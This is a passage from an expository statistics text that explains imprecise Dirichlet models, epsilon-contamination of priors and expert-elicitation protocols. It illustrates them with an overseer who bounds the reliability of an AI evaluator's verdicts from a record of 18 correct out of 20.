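An overseer may want to record what kind of error the evaluator made. A Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to any number of categories. The uniform prior adds one imaginary observation to each category, so with K categories the probability that the next verdict is right is (a + 1)/(n + K). For the running record this is 0.86 if the overseer distinguishes only right and wrong. If the overseer distinguishes ten kinds of error, K is 11 and the probability falls to 19/31, or 0.61, although the evaluator's verdicts are the same.

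Walley wanted conclusions not to depend on how someone divides up the possible outcomes, especially when nobody knows in advance what outcomes are possible, as with a bag of marbles of unknown colours. The imprecise Dirichlet model meets this requirement because its set of priors includes every way of dividing the s imaginary observations among the categories. One prior assigns all of them to right verdicts and another assigns none, so the bounds for s = 2 stay at 0.818 and 0.909 however many types of error are listed.

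The same holds for any part of the table. The bounds for flagging the next flawed output would be 0.571 and 0.857 whether the overseer applied the model to the five flawed outputs alone or to all four cells of the record. Bernard explains that the full s applies to each subset of categories, because some priors in the set place all of it on that subset.

To compare flawed and sound outputs, the overseer can use a separate model with s = 1 for each, as Bernard describes for the groups of patients in a medical trial. The expected value of Youden's J then lies between 0.54 and 0.77. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, adds that with these models, the upper probability that the first group does no better than the second equals the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two-by-two tables. For the running record, the upper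 probability that J is zero or negative is therefore 76/15,504, or 0.005. This is also the chance, calculated earlier, that an evaluator flagging five outputs at random would catch at least four of the flawed ones.

### Learning too fast and never learning

Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, suggests reading s as a learning rate, although a larger s means slower learning. Very small and very large values of s are both useless to an overseer.

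As s approaches 0, the set shrinks to Haldane's prior, under which the estimated reliability equals the observed frequency. After a single right verdict, this prior implies that the next verdict is certain to be right, and if the evaluator has caught all five flawed outputs it was shown, the prior implies that it will never miss one.

With no upper limit on s, the set contains a prior with a million imaginary wrong verdicts. After the record's 18 right verdicts, that prior gives a probability of about 0.00002 that the next verdict is right. Enough further checks would outweigh the imaginary verdicts, but the set always contains another prior with a larger s, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1 however many checks the overseer makes. The general reason, according to Bernard, is that mixtures of Dirichlet distributions can approximate any distribution, so a set with every s amounts to the set of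 all possible priors. An overseer who starts with that set can't narrow the bounds, like someone drawing from the urn of blue and yellow marbles.

A model with a fixed s learns because its priors aren't completely uninformative. They allow the probability that the first verdict is right to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but they assume that verdicts tend to resemble each other. The probability that the first two verdicts will be both right or both wrong is lowest for the prior with t = 1/2, where it equals 1 − s/(2(s + 1)). Before anyone has checked a verdict, this probability is therefore at least 2/3 at s = 2 and at least 3/4 at s = 1. The overseer makes this substantive assumption by choosing s.

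### The case for s between 1 and 2

Bernard's lectures recommend s = 1 or s = 2. One argument for these values is that a cautious model should not exclude the answer given by any reasonable prior that statisticians have proposed to express ignorance. For right and wrong verdicts, the total weight is 0 for Haldane's prior, 1 for Jeffreys' and Perks' priors, and 2 for the uniform prior.

At s = 1, the model already covers all of them on questions about whether the reliability is above some threshold. The uniform prior adds one right and one wrong verdict, so its answer lies between those of the members that add only a wrong verdict or only a right one. Other questions require s = 2. Under the uniform prior, the first two verdicts agree with probability 2/3, which is outside the model's range at s = 1 but just inside it at s = 2.

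This argument is weaker when there are many categories. With ten kinds of error and one category for right verdicts, including the uniform prior would require s = 11. Bernard avoids this by dropping the uniform and Jeffreys priors when K is large, arguing that they then give unreasonable results. That may well be correct, but someone then has to decide which priors are reasonable before the list can be used to set s. Bernard has a separate argument for s = 2 when outcomes are scores on a scale and the question is about their average. A prior with the weight of one imaginary observation at each end of the scale, and almost no weight in between, makes the average nearly uniform, and the model includes that prior only if s is at least 2.

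Another argument appeals to overseers who want a statement that both a Bayesian and a frequentist would accept. Bernard traces it to a 1964 paper by Thatcher on predicting the number of successes in a future batch. Thatcher compared frequentist confidence limits for that number with the Bayesian limits from a beta prior. The lower limits match only if the prior consists of one imaginary failure, and the upper limits only if it consists of one imaginary success. No single prior gives both, and Thatcher considered allowing more than one. These two priors are the ends of Walley's set at s = 1.

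Suppose an overseer is about to send the evaluator ten more outputs. With s = 1, the most pessimistic prior brings the counts to 18 right and 3 wrong verdicts, which gives a probability of 0.974 that at least six of the next ten verdicts will be right. With s = 2, the probability is 0.952. The overseer could therefore plan for at most four wrong verdicts in the batch at the 95% level with either value of s. With s = 1, this is also an ordinary confidence limit.

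The third argument, from Walley's 2002 paper, concerns the decision to stop checking. Suppose the overseer wants to test the hypothesis that the evaluator's accuracy is at most 0.8. If the plan was to check exactly 20 verdicts, an evaluator with an accuracy of 0.8 would get 18 or more right with a probability of 0.206. If the plan was to continue until the second wrong verdict, the probability of needing at least 20 checks would be only 0.083. The p-value depends on the overseer's plan, even when the verdicts are identical. In a smaller example from Bernard, with 8 successes in 10 trials and a threshold of 1/2, the p-value ranges from 0.011 to 0.055, on both sides of the usual 0.05 cut-off, depending on the stopping rule and how one counts ties.

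Many statisticians accept the likelihood principle, under which only the likelihood of the actual record should matter. Others insist that a method should rarely mislead in repeated use, whatever the truth is. Walley showed that s = 1 satisfies both demands for a large class of stopping rules, called monotone. A rule is monotone if, whenever it stops at given counts of right and wrong verdicts, it would also stop if both counts were at least as high. Stopping after 20 checks is monotone, and so is stopping at the second error. For every monotone rule, the model's upper probability for the hypothesis is at least as large as the p-value. For the running record it is 0.206, which equals the p-value under the plan of 20 checks and exceeds the p-value under the plan of stopping at the second error. The 95% regions at s = 1 also keep their coverage under every monotone rule. The proof covers only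 one-sided hypotheses and one-sided or equal-tailed intervals, but an overseer will rarely need anything else.

An overseer can easily break the condition. "Keep checking until 90% of the verdicts are right" isn't monotone, because it would stop at 9 right and 1 wrong but not at 9 right and 2 wrong. A developer who hopes for a good result may follow such a rule without writing it down. Walley's paper also gives a more cautious method that is valid under any stopping rule. The method keeps every reliability whose likelihood is at least 5% of the average likelihood over all reliabilities. For 18 right out of 20, this gives a region from 0.59 to 0.996, compared with 0.68 to 0.99 from the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1.

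All three arguments set a minimum for s, but none sets a maximum. The interval for a larger s always contains the interval for a smaller one, so s = 10 would also cover the standard priors and keep its coverage under monotone stopping rules. The only objection to it is that the answers are too vague, and people will disagree about how much vagueness they can tolerate. In 2006, Bernard listed finding a principle for an upper bound as an open question. Such a principle can hardly come from the record, because s determines how much weight the record gets.

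### Where the intervals mislead

The next-verdict bounds often exclude the evaluator's true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.85 and the overseer checks 20 verdicts. At s = 2, the interval from a/22 to (a + 2)/22 contains 0.85 only if the evaluator gets exactly 17 or 18 right, which happens 47% of the time. At s = 1, the evaluator must get exactly 17 right, which happens 24% of the time. Coverage falls as the record grows, because the interval's width shrinks faster than the sampling error. With 200 checks and s = 2, the interval contains the true value only about 16% of the time.

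This isn't a flaw in the model, because those bounds were never meant as a confidence region. But an overseer should probably publish them only alongside the 95% region from the same set.

Rare errors cause a different problem. Bernard considers 100 observations without a single error and asks whether the error rate is at most 0.001. The bounds for the next observation look reassuring, since the probability of an error is at most 1/101 at s = 1 and 2/102 at s = 2. Yet the probability that the error rate is at most 0.001 runs from 0.095 to 1 at s = 1, and from 0.005 to 1 at s = 2. (Bernard prints 0 and 0.905 as the bounds at s = 1, but by the formulas given with them these belong to the opposite claim, that the error rate is above 0.001.)

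So the overseer learns almost nothing from 100 error-free checks about whether the evaluator's error rate is at most 0.001. At s = 1, the width of the probability interval for a threshold question equals the probability that an evaluator exactly at the threshold would have produced the record. An evaluator with an error rate of 0.001 has a 90.5% chance of getting through 100 checks without an error, so the interval is 0.905 wide. For the running record and a threshold of 0.8, this probability is 0.137, the difference between 0.931 and 0.794. To raise the lower probability of an error rate of at most 0.001 to 0.95, the overseer would need about 3,000 checks without an error.

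Bernard uses the example to argue against the common view that the choice of prior stops mattering once there is plenty of data. After 100 clean checks, the uniform prior gives the claim about the error rate a probability of 0.10, Jeffreys' prior gives 0.35 and Haldane's gives 1. An overseer who picked one of these priors could report very different degrees of confidence from the same data, and only the width of the set would show how much the result depended on that choice.

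A second example from the lectures has 115 observations in a two-by-two table, with counts of 0, 4, 4 and 107. These could be the results of two evaluators who judged the same outputs and were each wrong four times, but never on the same output. An overseer who wants to use one as a backup for the other needs to know whether they are wrong together less often than chance would predict. At s = 1, the probability that they are ranges from 0.13 to 1. The four standard priors cover most of that range, giving 1 (Haldane), 0.65 (Perks), 0.43 (Jeffreys) and 0.20 (uniform). (Bernard prints 0 to 0.87, but that is again the range for the opposite claim.) With so few errors, even independent evaluators would usually have none in common, so finding none is weak evidence for the claim.

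### Objections, and a model without priors

Several statisticians criticised the model in the discussion published with Walley's original paper, and Coolen and Augustin collected the main complaints in 2005. One is that a single observation changes the model's probabilities too much. After one right verdict, the lower probability of another is 1/(1 + s), or 1/2 at s = 1 and 1/3 at s = 2. This does seem high for marbles of unknown colours, since one red marble is very little evidence of how many other colours there are. The complaint is weaker for an evaluator whose verdicts can only be right or wrong, but few overseers would want to rely on a lower probability of 1/2 from one check.

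The other objections concern outcomes not yet seen. Suppose an overseer has collected 20 flawed outputs and sorted them by type of flaw. A new type on the next flawed output would be a surprise if all 20 were the same type, but would seem likely if all 20 were different. At s = 2 the imprecise Dirichlet model gives a new type a probability between 0 and 0.09 in both cases, because it uses only the total and the count for the category in question. This is the most serious objection for an overseer who worries about unfamiliar failures.

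Coolen and Augustin propose a method without priors. It uses a wheel on which each category occupies one unbroken segment of unknown size, with a pointer that is equally likely to stop anywhere. The n past observations are n lines that divide the wheel into n slices, and the next observation is equally likely to fall into any slice. A slice between two lines of the same category must belong to that category. A slice between lines of different categories could belong to either, or to a category that nobody has seen. The lower probability of a category is the share of slices that must belong to it, and the upper probability is the share that could.

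With 18 right and 2 wrong verdicts, 17 slices lie between two right verdicts, one lies between the two wrong ones, and two are on the borders. The probability that the next verdict is right is therefore between 17/20 and 19/20 (0.85 and 0.95). In general, once both right and wrong verdicts have occurred, the bounds are (a − 1)/n and (a + 1)/n. For the next flawed output, the bounds are 0.60 and 1. After a single right verdict, they are still 0 and 1, because a category gets a positive lower probability only when it has appeared twice. For the 20 flawed outputs, the upper probability of a new type is 0.05 if they are all alike and 1 if they are all different. This is much closer to common sense than 0.09 in both cases.

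The drawback is that the answer depends on how the overseer keeps the record. If the right verdicts are split into flagged flaws and passed sound outputs, and the wrong ones into misses and false alarms, the wheel has four segments and four border slices. The probability that the next verdict is right then lies between 0.80 and 1 instead of between 0.85 and 0.95. Coolen and Augustin defend this by arguing that a more detailed description needs more data to reach the same precision. That is reasonable if the overseer will use the detail. If the question is only whether the next verdict will be right, it's hard to see why recording more detail about past verdicts should make the evaluator's reliability less certain, and Walley's requirement seems better.

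Their method is also limited to predicting future observations, so it can't be used to assess whether the true accuracy exceeds 0.8. They acknowledge that the imprecise Dirichlet model allows a much wider range of inferences and makes it easier to include prior judgements. For the running record, the two methods differ by only a few percentage points on the next verdict. The choice matters more for a list of failure types, where the wheel has a clear advantage.

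Neither method makes the next-verdict bounds likely to contain the true accuracy. Martin describes an alternative by Thierry Denoeux that is meant to do so. Denoeux starts from a confidence region for the long-run frequencies and takes the lowest and highest probability of the next observation within that region. With two categories and a 95% level, the formula reduces to the Wilson interval, which puts the probability that the next verdict in the running record is right between 0.70 and 0.97. The overseer has to choose a confidence level instead of s, and on short records the coverage can still fall below that level, as it does for the Wilson interval. The lower bound of 0.70 is below the 0.80 that the earlier policy requires, so the overseer would escalate.

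## Epsilon-contamination: a best guess with a share of doubt

The imprecise Dirichlet model suits an overseer who has no opinion about the evaluator. Many overseers do have one, perhaps because the same developer's previous evaluator did well, but would not want to stake everything on it. Epsilon-contamination lets them keep the opinion and attach a number to their doubt. Let P be the distribution they would choose if they had to pick one, and let ε be a share between 0 and 1. The credal set then contains every mixture

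(1 − ε) × P + ε × Q,

where Q can be any distribution at all. At ε = 0 the set contains only P, and at ε = 1 it contains every distribution. In between, the lower probability of an event A is (1 − ε)P(A), because Q may rule the event out, and the upper probability is (1 − ε)P(A) + ε, because Q may make it certain. If P gives an event a probability of 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the bounds are 0.18 and 0.28.

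An overseer can apply epsilon-contamination to the prior for the evaluator's reliability or to the cases the evaluator will meet in future. The two formulas look alike but describe different doubts, and more checking reduces only the doubt about the prior.

### From faulty measurements to doubtful priors

Peter Huber used such mixtures in 1964 to model measurement errors. He assumed that most measurements have normally distributed errors, but that a known share ε of them may contain gross errors of unknown form. Even slight contamination can ruin an ordinary average. Huber looked for the estimator with the best worst-case performance over all symmetric contaminations, and found a compromise between the mean and the median. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions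 of what it means for a statistical model to be only approximately valid.

In 1973 Huber applied the mixture to the prior instead of the data and derived the range of posterior probabilities when Q is unrestricted. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, developed this into a general method. They start from an elicited prior, and ε is the amount of error they consider possible in it. Walley lists two other names for the same sets, "gross error models" and "linear-vacuous mixtures". The second name fits because the set combines an ordinary probability distribution with a share that can be distributed in any way.

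### Doubt about the prior

Suppose the overseer wants to know how strongly the record supports a claim A about the evaluator, such as "its accuracy is at least 0.8". Three quantities matter:

- L(θ), the likelihood of a true accuracy θ, as in the likelihood-ratio method
- m, the average of L(θ) under the base prior P, known as the marginal likelihood
- p, the posterior probability of A under the base prior alone

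Bayes' rule divides the part of the record's probability that comes from accuracies in A by the whole of it. The base prior contributes (1 − ε)mp to the part inside A and (1 − ε)m to the whole. The contamination Q contributes ε times its own average likelihood, which we can split into x from accuracies inside A and y from those outside. The posterior probability of A is therefore

[(1 − ε)mp + εx] / [(1 − ε)m + ε(x + y)].

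This rises with x and falls with y. To make it as small as possible, Q should put nothing inside A and everything on the single accuracy outside A that fits the record best. Then x is zero and y is the largest likelihood outside A:

lower bound = (1 − ε)mp / [(1 − ε)m + ε × (largest likelihood outside A)].

To make it as large as possible, Q should put everything on the best-fitting accuracy inside A:

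upper bound = [(1 − ε)mp + ε × (largest likelihood inside A)] / [(1 − ε)m + ε × (largest likelihood inside A)].

For 18 right out of 20 and a uniform base prior, m is 1/3990, or 0.00025. The base posterior probability that the accuracy is at least 0.8 is 0.82. The best-fitting accuracy inside A is 0.9, with a likelihood of 0.00150. Outside A, the likelihood is highest just below 0.8, where it approaches 0.00072.

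| ε | Probability that the accuracy is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 to 0.93 |
| 10/19 | 0.20 to 0.98 |

The range at ε = 0.1 is 0.27 wide, although only a tenth of the prior is in doubt. The uniform prior spreads its weight over all accuracies, including many that fit the record badly, so its average likelihood is low. A spike just below 0.8 has nearly three times that likelihood, so the record raises its probability from 10% to 24%, which lowers the 0.82 to 0.62. A spike at 0.9 fits even better, and its probability rises from 10% to 40%.

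The base posterior probability that the evaluator's sensitivity is at least 0.8 is 0.34. With ε = 0.1, this probability ranges from 0.27 to 0.49, compared with 0.10 to 0.74 under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2. The contaminated set gives a much narrower range, but with only five flawed outputs, most of that precision comes from the uniform prior, which still holds nine tenths of the weight.

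### Doubt about future cases

The overseer may have no quarrel with the prior and still worry that the evaluator will meet outputs unlike those in the record. Suppose that its accuracy is θ on outputs like the checked ones, and that a share ε of future outputs is of another kind. Its accuracy on those could be anything from 0 to 1, so its overall accuracy lies between

(1 − ε)θ and (1 − ε)θ + ε.

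With θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the range is 0.81 to 0.91. It extends further below 0.9 than above it because the true reliability could be as much as 0.9 lower than the best guess but at most 0.1 higher.

The formula treats θ as known. To allow for sampling error as well, the overseer can apply it to both ends of a parameter region. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the running record, 0.68 to 0.99, then becomes 0.61 to 0.99. With 180 right out of 200, the interval of 0.85 to 0.94 becomes 0.76 to 0.94, which is twice as wide.

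If a tenth of the flawed outputs and a tenth of the sound ones are unlike those in the record, Youden's J for the running record changes from 0.73 to a range of 0.56 to 0.76. The lower end assumes that the evaluator gets every unfamiliar output wrong, which would require it to separate flawed outputs from sound ones perfectly and then reverse every verdict. If its verdicts on those outputs are at worst uninformative, J cannot fall below 0.9 × 0.73, or 0.66.

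### The link with the imprecise Dirichlet model

The next-verdict bounds of the imprecise Dirichlet model have exactly this form. Set θ to the observed frequency a/n and ε to s/(n + s). The remaining share is then n/(n + s), so

(1 − ε)θ = [n/(n + s)] × (a/n) = a/(n + s).

Adding ε gives (a + s)/(n + s), the model's upper bound. At s = 2, an overseer with 20 checked verdicts in effect leaves 2/22, or about 9%, of the probability for the next verdict unassigned between correct and incorrect.

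With 200 verdicts, that share drops to about 1%. This is reasonable if the overseer's only problem is too little data, which is the problem s represents. A fixed ε represents doubt about whether the data are relevant, and more data of the same kind cannot resolve that doubt. Further checks on familiar outputs make the estimate of θ more precise, but they don't show how the evaluator handles unfamiliar ones. To keep ε at 0.1, the overseer would have to raise s in proportion to the number of verdicts, from 2.2 at 20 verdicts to 22 at 200 and 222 at 2,000.

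The table below gives the lower and upper probability that the next verdict is right. When the doubt is about the prior, each prior in the set yields its own posterior average, and the table shows the smallest and the largest.

| Record | ε = 0.1 on the prior | ε = 0.1 on future cases | Dirichlet model, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.847 to 0.890 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.818 to 0.909 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.884 to 0.910 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.891 to 0.901 |
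| 1,800 of 2,000 | 0.893 to 0.907 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.899 to 0.900 |

A longer record narrows the range when the doubt concerns the prior. According to *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures* (Sivaganesan, 1996), this holds for most, if not all, classes of priors statisticians have studied. For the claim that accuracy is at least 0.8, with ε = 0.1, a record of 180 out of 200 raises the lower probability from 0.62 to above 0.998.

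More data can widen the range, however, when the claim's threshold equals the observed accuracy. For "the accuracy is at least 0.9", the range at ε = 0.1 is 0.21 to 0.61 after 18 right out of 20 and 0.15 to 0.82 after 180 out of 200. As the record grows, a well-placed spike fits it increasingly better than a prior that spreads its weight. Here a spike just below 0.9, which makes the claim false, fits as well as one at 0.9, which makes it true. An overseer who sets the pass mark at the evaluator's observed accuracy should therefore not expect further checks with the same score to settle whether the claim is true.

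Doubt about future cases can rule out relying on the evaluator, however long its record. Under the earlier policy of relying on the evaluator only if the lower bound is at least 0.80, an evaluator with θ = 0.9 passes if ε is no more than 0.11. If ε exceeds 0.20, even an evaluator that never errs on familiar outputs fails. The overseer would then have to check some of the unfamiliar outputs or keep them away from the evaluator.

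### Priors that nobody would hold

The lower bound of 0.62 depends on a prior that nobody believes, with a tenth of its weight on a single accuracy just below 0.8. Worse, the location of that weight changes with the claim being assessed. For the claim that the accuracy is at least 0.7, the weight is just below 0.7. Critics can reasonably ask why an overseer should pay attention to a bound based on such a prior.

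Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, answer this objection for safety-critical software, such as a nuclear power plant's protection system. Their assessor states only how likely the software's failure probability is to fall in each of several intervals, without giving a base prior. They then look for the prior that meets these constraints and gives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation. That prior also consists of spikes, but they argue that the constraints represent what the assessor believes and the spikes are just the most cautious reading of those constraints. They add that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another.

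This reply seems right about what the bound means. The bound guarantees that no prior in the set gives the claim less support, and it doesn't have to be anyone's opinion to do that. But the reply doesn't show that the guarantee is worth what is given up for it, and an overseer who finds the spikes implausible has reason to exclude them.

Some spikes are quite credible. An evaluator with a broken parser might pass every output, and one that misreads its instructions might do no better than a coin flip. An overseer worried only about the coin-flip case can restrict Q to a spike at 0.5. With the running record, this spike barely affects the posterior probability of the claim, which stays at 0.82, because a coin is very unlikely to get 18 right out of 20. The wide range at ε = 0.1 comes from priors that place the doubtful share almost exactly where it shifts the posterior probability most.

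### Restricting the contamination

Berger and Berliner consider two narrower classes besides the unrestricted one: contaminations that are symmetric with a single peak, and contaminations that leave the whole mixture with a single peak. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) derives the resulting ranges for single-peaked contaminations, with and without symmetry.

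Requiring a single peak does not by itself exclude a spike, since a spike is the limit of ever narrower peaks. The restriction is effective only if it also fixes the peak's location or limits its height. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, does both by requiring the mixture to peak where the base prior does and setting an upper limit on its height there.

One of Sivaganesan's examples shows how much restricting Q matters. The measurement has a standard error of 1, and the base prior is centred on 0 with a variance of 2. If the measurement is 1, the base prior leads to a 95% interval from −0.93 to 2.27. At ε = 0.1, the probability of that interval ranges only from 0.945 to 0.951 under the restriction, whereas the formulas for unrestricted Q would give 0.86 to 0.96. If the measurement is 3, far from the base prior's centre, the probability of the new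 95% interval ranges from 0.861 to 0.963, compared with 0.55 to 0.97 for unrestricted Q. Even the restricted range widens when the data and the base prior disagree, which is when an overseer would most want a warning.

Quantile restrictions limit how much probability the contamination can move across certain points. In another of Sivaganesan's examples, a child scores 115 on an intelligence test, and the question is whether the child's true level is above 100. If every prior in the set has a single peak at 100 and a median of 100, the probability that it is ranges from 0.89 to 0.91 at ε = 0.1. With neither condition, the range is 0.82 to 0.92.

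For the evaluator, the restrictions work out as follows, again with a uniform base prior and ε = 0.1.

| Contaminations allowed | Probability that the accuracy is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Any distribution | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| Those that give accuracies of at least 0.8 a probability of 0.2, as the base prior does | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Those with a single peak at 0.9 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| Symmetric ones with a single peak at 0.5 | 0.79 to 0.82 |

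The quantile restriction mostly lowers the upper end, because only a fifth of the contamination can now be placed at 0.9. Requiring the contamination to have a single peak at 0.9, which an overseer might justify by the results of similar evaluators, raises the lower end to 0.80 and leaves the upper end unchanged, because it rules out the spike just below 0.8 but allows one at 0.9.

The narrowest range in the table is the least trustworthy. Contaminations symmetric around 0.5 are mathematically natural because 0.5 is the centre of the uniform prior, but they imply that if the base prior is wrong, the evaluator is probably about as accurate as a coin flip. The record makes such accuracies very improbable, so the contamination barely widens the range. This narrowness comes from the choice of shape and isn't evidence that the evaluator is good. An overseer should choose the shape using knowledge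 about evaluators, and should be suspicious if a shape chosen for convenience makes the range much narrower.

The intervals that Salako and Muhammad use are a quantile restriction without a base prior, and the result depends heavily on how fine they are. Suppose an overseer divides the accuracies at 0.5 and 0.8 and gives the three intervals probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The lower probability of the claim is zero, because all of the top interval's probability could be on perfect accuracy, which the two wrong verdicts rule out. With ten equal intervals of probability 0.1 each, the claim's probability ranges from 0.45 to 0.95. As the intervals become finer, the result approaches that of an ordinary prior, as Salako and Muhammad show for their own problem.

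Statisticians had another reason to restrict Q. Some prefer to measure how fast the posterior average starts to change as ε rises from zero, which is easier to calculate than a full range. If Q is unrestricted, this rate doesn't fall to zero as the data grow. For a long record and a uniform base prior it stays near 0.24, so a doubtful share of 0.01 can move the estimated accuracy by about 0.0024. As the record grows, a spike has to be closer to the observed accuracy to remain plausible, but it gains enough weight there to make up for the shorter distance.

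In the 1996 paper, Sivaganesan showed that the rate does fall if the contaminations' densities have a common upper limit, in proportion to at most 1/√n. If their slopes also have a common limit, it falls at least as fast as 1/n. Fabrizio Ruggeri, who discussed the paper, took this as evidence that the class of priors caused the problem, not the measure, and that excluding some priors, often unreasonable ones, would fix it. He also noted that excluding spikes alone isn't enough, because a very tall, narrow peak has nearly the same effect.

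### What evidence could fix ε

The overseer cannot get ε from the track record. Berger and Berliner study choosing the prior in the set that makes the data most probable. With unrestricted Q, that prior is the mixture with its spike at the observed accuracy of 0.9, the same one that produced the upper bound of 0.89. Choosing ε the same way would always give ε = 1, because a spike at 0.9 makes the record six times as probable as the uniform prior does. The resulting prior would assign probability 1 to the evaluator's true accuracy being exactly 0.9.

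When ε represents doubt about future cases, it is the share of real outputs that are unlike the record, so the overseer can try to count them. One possible estimate is the share of cases that nobody can check. Counting gives ε a clear meaning, though someone still has to decide which outputs are unlike the record.

The overseer can't find ε for a prior by counting, but might look at earlier evaluators whose accuracy eventually became well known. If one in ten of those accuracies would have been very improbable under the base prior, an ε of around 0.1 has some support. This only works if the base prior makes some accuracies very improbable. A uniform prior doesn't, so no history of evaluators could show it to be wrong in this sense, and it's hard to say what a 10% chance of error in it would mean.

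Walley offers a way to choose ε that requires no history. Suppose the overseer wants a guarantee that, for any α up to 0.1, a true claim has at most an α chance of receiving an upper probability of α or below. An ε of at least 10/19, slightly more than half, is enough. This number does not depend on the base prior or on how the data were collected, so the guarantee holds under any rule for when to stop checking. If only two reliabilities are possible and the base prior gives them equal weight, an ε of 1/19 is enough.

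The drawback is a very wide range. For the running record with ε = 10/19, the probability that the accuracy is at least 0.8 lies between 0.20 and 0.98, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1. Walley concedes that people may find the method too cautious for most practical problems, and favours the Dirichlet approach for right-or-wrong data, although its guarantee is weaker.

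Extreme caution is sometimes appropriate, however. Walley reanalyses a clinical trial in which 11 patients received a new treatment, all successfully, and one patient received the standard treatment, which failed. The same numbers could describe a new evaluator with 11 right verdicts out of 11 and an old one whose only verdict was wrong. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the old option is at least as good is 0.011, which Walley considers unreasonable because only one patient received the standard treatment. The upper probability is 0.083 under the Dirichlet model with s = 1, and 0.47 under the epsilon-contamination model with ε = 10/19. Published p-values for the trial ranged from 0.00049 to 0.62, depending on the choice of test, so an inconclusive answer seems reasonable.

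The remaining source for ε is the overseer's own judgement, which is how Berger and Berliner introduce it. One could ask the overseer how far off each of the base prior's probabilities might be. Under the uniform prior, the probability that accuracy is at least 0.8 is 0.2. If the overseer would accept a probability as high as 0.3, the upper-probability formula, 0.2(1 − ε) + ε, gives ε = 0.125. But the same prior gives a probability of 0.5 that accuracy is below 0.5, and an overseer who expects evaluators to be reasonably good might accept a probability as low as 0.3. That requires ε = 0.4. The set has only one ε, so it would have to be 0.4, and the upper probability that accuracy is at least 0.8 would rise to 0.52, well above the 0.3 the overseer would accept. An overseer who can answer such questions will often do better to use the answers themselves as bounds.

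## Bounds elicited from experts

People who have built or used similar evaluators can often say something about a new one's reliability before anyone has checked its verdicts. An overseer can turn their answers into a credal set without choosing a base prior or a value of ε. The form of the set depends on what the overseer asks them.

### What to ask an expert

The simplest approach is to ask the expert for a range that contains the accuracy. Taken literally, an answer of 0.70 to 0.90 gives zero probability to any accuracy outside that range, so no later record could make 0.95 plausible. Few experts mean it that strictly, so it is safer to ask for quantiles. An expert who gives 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles puts 5% of the probability below 0.70, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above 0.90. The quantiles don't determine how the probability is spread within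 each interval, so the credal set contains every prior that matches them.

An expert can commit to even less by making a partial statement, such as "I am 60% sure that the miss rate is at most 5%", where the miss rate is 1 minus the sensitivity.

Experts find it easier to answer questions about things they have observed. Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues (2022) make this point about product lifetimes in *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*. The usual scale parameter is the time by which 63% of units have failed, but engineers who typically see 10% fail know more about the time by which 5% have failed. Similarly, an overseer should ask experts how many of the next 20 flawed outputs the evaluator would miss, and let the analyst set the parameters of a beta distribution.

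The overseer should also ask experts for their bounds before showing them the track record. An expert who has seen 18 correct verdicts out of 20 will probably give a reliability close to 0.90, and updating that opinion on the record would count the same 20 verdicts twice.

Even a modest-looking interval from an expert can outweigh the real record. A beta distribution with 90% of its probability between 0.70 and 0.90 is equivalent to about 40 imaginary verdicts, twice the number of real verdicts in the running record. If the expert was overconfident and the interval should have been twice as wide, the opinion is equivalent to only about 10.

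### Three protocols

A protocol sets out who answers what, in which order, and what happens to the answers. Three are in wide use.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) aims to bring experts to agreement. A facilitator first gives the experts the same summary of the evidence and some practice in judging probabilities. Each expert then privately writes down plausible limits, a median and usually quartiles. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows these distributions to the group, which discusses the differences. The group then settles on one distribution, which should describe what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This is a single prior, so an overseer who wants a credal set also has to keep the private answers.

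IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The experts then see the anonymous answers and discuss them, but don't have to agree. Each expert answers again in private, and the facilitator combines the second answers mathematically.

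Experts choose their own confidence levels in IDEA, so the facilitator first rescales their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert is 70% confident that an evaluator's accuracy is between 0.75 and 0.95, with a best guess of 0.88. To get a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which gives 0.71 to 0.97. This is only a rule of thumb, and it can push the upper end past 1 when the accuracy is high.

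Cooke's classical method tests the experts. According to Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, it works as follows:

1. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantities of interest. They do the same for a set of calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.
2. The analyst counts how many true answers fall below the expert's 5% quantile, between the 5% quantile and the median, between the median and the 95% quantile, and above that. For a good expert, the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
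3. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value of a test that compares the counts with those shares. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
4. A second score, for information, rewards narrow distributions.
5. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get none.

Suppose that, on ten calibration questions, two true answers are below an expert's 5% quantile, four are in each middle interval and none is above the 95% quantile. The expert's statistical accuracy is 0.30. A second expert's 90% intervals contain nine of the ten answers, as they should, but all ten answers are above the medians. The second expert's statistical accuracy is 0.003 because the medians are consistently too low. Even if the second expert's information score were three times as high, the first would get 97% of the weight. Colson and Cooke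 see this as an advantage, because experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving very narrow ranges.

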